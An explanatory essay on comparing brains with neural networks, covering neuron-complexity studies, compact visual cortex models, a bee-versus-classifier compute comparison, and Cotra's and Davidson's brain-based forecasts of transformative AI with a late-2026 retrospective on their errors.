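Even among mammals, neurons may differ in how much they compute. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared them in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (PNAS, July 2026). They used a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how badly it imitated each neuron, whereas the earlier method enlarged the network until it could imitate the neuron.

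They trained the network on detailed simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three from each of four levels of the cortex. As before, the input was random spikes and the network had to predict the cell's voltage and spikes. They then converted the AUC into a score called the Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000·(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000·(1 − 0.9)).

The denominator of 2 scales the index so that it is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when the AUC is 0.9. Neurons that are harder to model have a higher index. Each network was trained three times from different starting weights, and only the lowest index was kept, from the most successful run.

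The human neurons averaged 0.380 and the rat neurons 0.224. No human neuron scored as low as any rat neuron. The scores for single cells in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data that the researchers released with the paper, give these averages for each level of the cortex:

| Layer of the cortex | Rat index | Human index | Network's error for human cells, compared with rat cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.210 | 0.422 | 2.7 times |
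| 4 | 0.228 | 0.378 | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.374 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 0.214 | 0.347 | 1.9 times |
| All | 0.224 | 0.380 | 2.1 times |

The last column reverses the logarithm, with error defined as 1 − AUC. A difference of 0.156 in the index means the error is about twice as large. It doesn't mean that a human neuron is equivalent to two rat neurons, because nobody knows how many more units it would take to halve the error.

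The choice of a three-layer network probably doesn't explain the result. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared one human and one rat cell using networks of several depths, and the human cell was harder to imitate at every depth.

Both the shape of the human cells and their synapses contributed to their higher scores. When every cell was given rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Of 58 measures of a cell's shape, the total area of its dendrites was the best predictor of the index and accounted for 74% of its variation. In the simulations, human synapses have more NMDA current than rat synapses, and this current rises more steeply with voltage.

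The difference between species therefore depends heavily on the values chosen for human synapses, and Aizenbud and colleagues cite one study that disagrees with the measurements those values are based on. Twelve simulated cells are also a small sample of either species. If the result holds, a count of neurons leaves out something that varies between animals. But the error is only about twice as large for human cells as for rat cells, while a human brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as a rat brain, so most of the difference between the two brains would still come from the number of neurons.

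### Small models of the visual cortex

A network can also have more parameters than its task requires. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied V4, an area of the macaque brain that responds to colours, textures and curves. They recorded neurons while monkeys looked at pictures, trained a network to predict the responses, and used the network to choose the next pictures. After several rounds, they had an accurate model with 60 million parameters.

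To compress it, they trained a smaller network to copy its predictions, then used a program to repeatedly remove the filters (sets of weights that detect one pattern across the image) that mattered least. The resulting network had about 10,000 parameters and was nearly as accurate. This also worked for an earlier visual area (V1) and a later one (IT).

ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work* explains that the small model is for a single neuron, so the experiment doesn't show that 10,000 parameters can replace the whole of V4. Separate models of this size for 6,000 neurons would take 60 million parameters again. Sharing filters between the models could reduce this total, because the compact models have similar filters in their early layers and differ mainly in how they combine them afterwards.

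Even so, the compact V4 model is much smaller than the network that imitates the simulated rat neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues used 9.2 million parameters to predict one cell's spikes from the signals at its synapses. The V4 model has only 10,000, although it starts from the picture and so must also account for what the eye and the earlier visual areas contribute to the cell's response. It can be this small because it predicts how strongly the cell responds to a picture, not the timing of every spike. A model's size seems to depend more on how much detail it must reproduce than on how many neurons are involved.

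MouseLand's *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex* reports a similar result. Two convolutional layers were enough to model V1 neurons in both mice and monkeys. Small models, each fitted to one neuron, performed as well as the best large ones.

These results don't show that a small network could see as well as a monkey. Mitya Chklovskii, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the work, says in the KIOS report *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* that AI systems need more than being made smaller to match human vision. People can recognise a friend with a tan or a new haircut from almost any angle, and Chklovskii thinks AI may need units based on newer knowledge of neurons to do this as well as people do.

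### Comparing a bee with an image classifier

Another way to test an equivalence is to find an animal and a network that do the same task about equally well and compare the resources they use. Eleni Shor, writing as guicost in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, did this for few-shot learning, in which the learner sorts pictures into categories after seeing one or a few examples of each. Shor wanted to check an informal claim that image models with about as much computing power as a bee's brain are about as good as bees at visual tasks.

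The data on bees come from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. Each honeybee flew into a maze, passed a sample picture, and then saw four pictures with a tube beside each. The tube next to the matching picture led to sugar water. Training lasted three days, and each bee made about 80 rewarded visits. During training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. In the final test, the bees had to choose a different picture of the same kind of thing: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

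Bees did no better when the pictures were identical. Shor suspects the bees couldn't see the pictures well, since they probably saw them at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

For the comparison, Shor chose a 2019 network that had to sort images of 32 by 32 pixels into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8% of the time. Shor estimates that the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices instead of four. Shor picked the least accurate network on a public list in order to get the one closest to the bees' accuracy.

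The network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per image. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, which Shor converted into FLOP with assumptions others had used for human brains. Shor counted only the third of the brain that deals most with vision and learning, and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to decide. This gave 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice, about 1,000 times as much as the network needs per image.

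Much of this factor comes from the conversion to FLOP. At two FLOP per connection, the network uses roughly 10 million connections per image, while a third of a bee's brain has about 330 million synapses, roughly 30 times as many. The rest comes from assumptions about how often synapses are active, how much computation each signal counts as and how long the bee takes. Shor treats the uncertainty in the conversion alone as a factor of about 100.

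The comparison is also unfair to the bee. Developers trained the network for this task, while the bees had learned only to match identical pictures and had to extend this to categories. A bee uses the same brain regions for flying, finding its way and much else. The bees may also sometimes have recognised the right picture but gone to another one. One reader of Shor's post argued that the factor of 1,000 should be divided by about 50, leaving the network ahead by a factor of 20. Another pointed out that the comparison includes the computation needed to use the network but not the much larger amount needed to train it.

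Bees also see pictures differently from a network. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a digital model of a bee's brain in which the insect's movements during flight help it produce clear signals with very few neurons. Some of the five seconds may therefore be time the bee spends getting a better view, which a network that receives one still image can't do.

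Choosing a different network would have changed the answer. By the time Shor wrote, the best networks scored about 90% on the same images. *Mind the (Data) Gap* (2025) compares how newer models learn from small numbers of labelled images. Large models that handle both text and images, including one with 72 billion parameters, soon stopped improving with more examples, while much smaller image encoders combined with a simple classifier kept improving. If a researcher found that a bee performed as well as one of these systems, the bee's equivalent in parameters would depend on which system the researcher had picked.

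### Neuron counts as a rough yardstick

Brains can be a useful guide to network size even if the conversion between them has large errors. Nervous systems range from 302 neurons in a tiny roundworm to about 86 billion in a person, a factor of almost 300 million, so an equivalence off by a factor of 1,000 would still rule out most of that range. Matching parameters with synapses has the most support. Spieler and colleagues needed about six parameters per synapse to imitate a cell, and the two sides of the bee comparison differ by a factor of about 30 in number of connections.

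Some abilities also appear in networks of about the expected size. The areas of the human cortex most involved in language make up roughly 6% of it, or about a billion neurons. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, these areas have 1 to 10 trillion synapses, and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fall within this range. But the areas that process sound are about as large, and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, with only about 1.5 billion parameters, transcribes speech nearly as well as people do. These areas have roughly 1,000 times as many connections as Whisper has parameters. The abilities in each pair don't match closely, since Kimi K3 can also write programs and the auditory cortex also handles music and the direction of sounds.

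The best argument against measuring artificial networks in neurons is that size alone doesn't determine what a network can do. Any animal scale based on parameters would rank Gopher four times higher than Chinchilla, which outperformed it. An untrained network has as many parameters as a trained one but can do nothing useful. Animal brains, by contrast, have been shaped by evolution and a lifetime of experience, so their neuron counts indirectly reflect both.

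Networks can also reuse parameters in ways that brains can't reuse synapses. A convolutional network that applies the same 1,000 weights at 10,000 places in an image has 1,000 parameters but 10 million connections, and a brain would need a separate synapse for each connection. A transformer likewise applies the same weights to every token in a text. For tasks with a lot of repetition, one parameter can replace thousands of synapses, which may partly explain why Whisper can be so small.

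The animal scale also suggests an order of abilities that doesn't apply to AI. By most of the equivalences, Kimi K3 is somewhere near a rat or a squirrel. It can write a working program, which no squirrel can do, but a squirrel can judge a jump between two moving branches and remember where it has buried its food. Neuron counts are more informative when comparing related animals, and parameter counts when comparing networks of the same design with similar training, because the factors these counts leave out are then roughly equal.

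## What the exponents do to forecasts based on the brain

The brain is the only system known to do everything that people can do, so some forecasters use it to estimate what human-level AI will cost. They estimate how much a brain computes, how large a model would have to be to compute as much, what it would cost to train that model, and when a developer could afford to do so. The exponent matters in the step from model size to training cost. Current models are much smaller than a brain, so a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in the estimated cost.

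### How much a brain computes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a person can do. After talking to more than 30 experts, Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating this number.

The mechanistic method counts signals at synapses, as Olin-Ammentorp's comparison with chips did. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. If representing each spike's effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, a computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks this range probably covers learning too, and that other kinds of signalling add little because most are slower or less precise.

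The functional method takes the compute a program needs to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether size means mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An older estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith puts less weight on these figures, partly because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain.

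The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP needed to match it, then matching it takes at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The fourth method, which Carlsmith only sketches, infers the brain's computing capacity from how much information it moves.

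Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary at under 10%. The higher figure is roughly what modeling the brain would require if each neuron needed a network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained. Later work suggests that network was far larger than necessary.

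A single H100 can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* put the price of renting that much computing at about $10 an hour on an older chip. So on Carlsmith's central estimate, the arithmetic for running a brain-sized system is already cheap. Such a system would also need a lot of memory, and someone would have to train it first.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast as before. Cotra's main formula for training compute is

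C = F · H · K·N^α.

F is the computation the model does in one subjective second, which is the time it takes to do as much thinking as a person does in one second. N is the number of parameters, K·N^α is the number of training examples, and H is the length of each example in subjective seconds.

Cotra assumes that engineers' designs are somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she sets F at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s rather than 10¹⁵. Existing networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass, and a model working at human speed might make 0.1 to 10 passes a second. From these ranges she chooses about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.

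H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the time it takes to tell whether the model has done well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but it could take months to find out which of two models is better at learning a new profession. Cotra thinks the horizon may have to be long because evolution selected animals for their ability to learn, and that selection worked over whole generations. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives

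10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Cotra's stated median for short horizons, which comes from whole probability distributions instead of single values, is lower, at about 10³¹. She combines it with five other estimates, or anchors:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
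| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

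The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a figure based on about 10²¹ tiny worms with about 10,000 FLOP/s each.

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then forecast how fast algorithms would improve, how fast chips would get cheaper and how much developers would spend. The resulting median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s.

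### The same brain with different exponents

In Cotra's formula, training compute for a fixed horizon grows as N^(1+α), or N^1.8, because F is proportional to N. This lies between the N^1.37 of Kaplan and colleagues and the N² of the Chinchilla study.

The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 1.4 trillion tokens. Cotra's brain-sized model has about 4,300 times as many parameters. The table scales Chinchilla up to that size to show how much the exponent matters. It treats each token as one example, so it leaves out the horizon.

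| Training cost grows as | Training text (trillion tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4,300 times |
| N^1.37 | 31 | 5.6 × 10²⁸ | 95,000 times |
| N^1.8 | 1,100 | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | 3.4 million times |
| N² | 6,000 | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 18 million times |

The lowest and highest results are 3.6 orders of magnitude apart. For any two exponents, the gap in orders of magnitude is the difference between the exponents times the logarithm of the size ratio:

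gap = (b₂ − b₁) · log₁₀(N₂/N₁).

A forecaster who started from a model with one billion parameters would get a gap of 5.5 orders of magnitude between the forecasts based on N and N². This gap shrinks as real models approach the size of a brain, so the exponent matters less.

Under N² scaling, the developer would also need almost 400 times as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. If that much useful text doesn't exist, the calculation describes a training run that nobody could carry out with text alone.

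An exponent above 1 also magnifies uncertainty about the brain. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude. If the number of parameters, N, rises in proportion to FLOP/s, the range for training compute spans four orders of magnitude when compute grows in proportion to N, 5.5 when it grows as N^1.37 and eight when it grows as N².

The horizon is even more uncertain. It ranges from one second to 32 years, a span of nine orders of magnitude whatever the exponent. Real training would probably mix examples of different lengths, so Cotra tried a simple rule in which a share q of the examples has the shortest length, the same share of the remainder has the next length, and so on. Nobody knew what q should be. With q = 0.8 the average horizon is 15 minutes, and with q = 0.2 it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long.

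### Brain size and the gap to full automation

Cotra's model estimates when transformative AI becomes affordable. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20% of the mental tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to being able to do all of them. The speed depends partly on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

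Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses brains to get a low estimate of this gap. People have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. Chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of the tasks even if evolution had prepared them for those tasks, so tripling a model's size might be enough to go from 20% to 100%. If cost grows as N², tripling the size takes nine times the compute, which Davidson rounds to ten. It would take 4.5 times the compute if cost grows as N^1.37, and three times if it grows as N.

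A comparison between people supports the same conclusion. Davidson assumes that a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, which is towards the top of the range implied by the correlation between brain volume and test scores. Tripling brain size takes between 11 and 12 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 60 points.

This calculation assumes that every 10% increase adds the same number of points, however large the brain already is. No healthy adult has a brain three times the normal size, so the data can't confirm this. The calculation also assumes that the correlation is entirely causal. If only half of the correlation were causal, tripling the brain would add 30 points.

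The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar problem, because people differ from them in more than brain size. Language lets each person learn from the experience of many others, which could make the effect of brain size look larger than it is. Davidson points out a bias in the other direction, since a larger model usually gets more training data, whereas people spend at most about twice as long learning as chimpanzees do. Tripling a model and its data together might therefore achieve more than tripling a brain.

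Both arguments also measure ability on a single scale, which Davidson considers a serious weakness. AI might do some tasks far better than people long before it can do others at all, which would make the gap between 20% and 100% much wider. Davidson's best guess is therefore that the gap is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. If developers closed a 10,000-fold gap only by training larger models, they would need models 100 times larger under N² and about 830 times larger under N^1.37.

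Davidson bases his forecast for the next step, from human-level AI to AI far more capable than people, mainly on research effort. He expects this step to take less than a year because human-level systems could do more than ten times as much research on algorithms as people do now. The figures for brain size would give a similar time if they held beyond the human range, because 60 more IQ points would take ten times the compute, and effective compute has recently grown about tenfold each year.

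### Objections from both sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objects that evolution and gradient descent use compute so differently that the total for one is a poor guide to the total for the other. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. Natural selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves, so a lifetime of computation in a brain has hardly any effect on the next generation's genes. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods whose advantage nobody could express as a reduction in compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, compares such methods to the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build in 1920.

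One of Cotra's examples supports the first objection. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By the estimate behind the evolution anchor, all animals' brains together do more than that in a second. If compute used by evolution and by gradient descent were comparable, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

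Cotra concludes from this only that training will probably need much less compute than evolution did, so the evolution anchor can still serve as an upper limit. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the whole method on these grounds. The defence works for the evolution anchor, which only requires gradient descent to be at least as efficient as natural selection. But an upper limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP rules out very little, and Cotra's median date depends mostly on the brain-sized models, which have 65% of the weight.

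Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks training could require far less compute. A brain that computes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. If researchers discovered a learning algorithm like the brain's, they could program it directly, without repeating evolution's search for it, and train it with about that much compute. Llama 3 405B took 38 times as much. In that case, developers have had enough hardware for years, and the exponents measured on language models would not describe the new algorithm.

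This possibility is closest to Cotra's lifetime anchor, which she gives a weight of only 5%. GPT-3 read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text but was much less useful than a person in almost any job. Babies may also start with knowledge that a network would have to learn, such as what a face looks like. Manufacturing a device typically takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as growing its natural counterpart. Finally, if 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP were enough, Cotra would have expected some company to have paid for such a training run already, or at least to have built systems with a huge economic effect.

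These are good reasons to doubt that existing methods could work with that amount of compute, but Byrnes is talking about a method that nobody has found. The experiments with limited text cut the amount needed by a factor of up to ten, but that is still far more text than a person needs. Forecasters can't predict from trends in compute when someone will close that gap, if anyone does.

A third criticism is that the brain adds little to the forecast. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* objects that Cotra's model has many free variables and produces a very wide range of compute requirements. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a LessWrong discussion, gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP without using the brain as a reference. Cotra's short, medium and genome anchors all have medians in that range. One participant thought the most useful part of Cotra's work was how it divides the forecast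 into required compute, algorithms, prices and spending.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The developers of the leading models don't publish their sizes, so the best evidence comes from open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1% as many as Cotra's brain-sized model. At a human reading speed of four words a second, it does about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use several times as much compute as the largest of 2025, which used 10²⁶ FLOP.

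Cotra wrote that her framework implied the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. The leading models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At least for this kind of work, models far smaller than a brain turned out to be useful. They are not transformative by Cotra's definition, since the world economy isn't growing anywhere near ten times as fast as before.

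The forecast date now looks about 20 years too late. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Davidson's model used the same distribution for the required compute, but added larger budgets and AI's own contribution to research, and got a median of 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 review by John Crox to trace the error. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and chip prices. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved by 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth.

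Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on that estimate than on any other part of the model. The study measured how quickly the compute needed to match a 2012 network had fallen. Progress on such an easy target turned out to be much slower than progress at the frontier.

The next table shows when the largest training run would reach each anchor's median if compute grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

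| Anchor | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³¹ FLOP | 2033 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2051 | 2037 |

Growth won't stay constant for that long. Cotra's median was later than most of these dates partly because spending can't keep rising at the same rate. The faster column is also optimistic if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the gain from better algorithms depends on increasing scale. But faster growth brings the medium-horizon date forward by nine years, even with the same exponent, horizon and estimate for the brain. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

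Of the three assumptions that determine the required compute, the exponent caused the least error in Cotra's forecast. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, her brain-sized model would need about nine times as many examples as she assumed. This increase is less than one year's growth at the recent rate, and it would have pushed her forecast later. The estimate of the brain's compute is harder to judge. Current models do valuable work with much less compute, but nobody knows how much a model would need to do everything a person can.

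The required compute depends most on Cotra's horizon, the time until feedback during training. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor has already failed, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds or hours and still isn't human-level. But those are tasks that a trained model can complete, and their length can be very different from the training horizon. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about 20. Language models do much of their learning by predicting the next token, and some can now work on a task for the equivalent of a day. This is evidence for shorter horizons, although developers also train models on longer tasks and don't publish how they divide compute between the two.

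Alexander also finds that the choice of horizon hardly affects Cotra's overall date, because the low and high anchors roughly cancel out and the medium one is near the average. This is true of the average, but if only one anchor is right, switching from a short to a long horizon moves the date in the table by 7 to 13 years.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the required compute was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That may be right, but no one can compare her estimate with a measured requirement until someone builds transformative AI. Some forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate the required compute. The AI Futures Model, as described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), still measures progress in effective compute, but it uses AI's current revenue and how much AI currently speeds up research to estimate how much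 is needed to automate coding.
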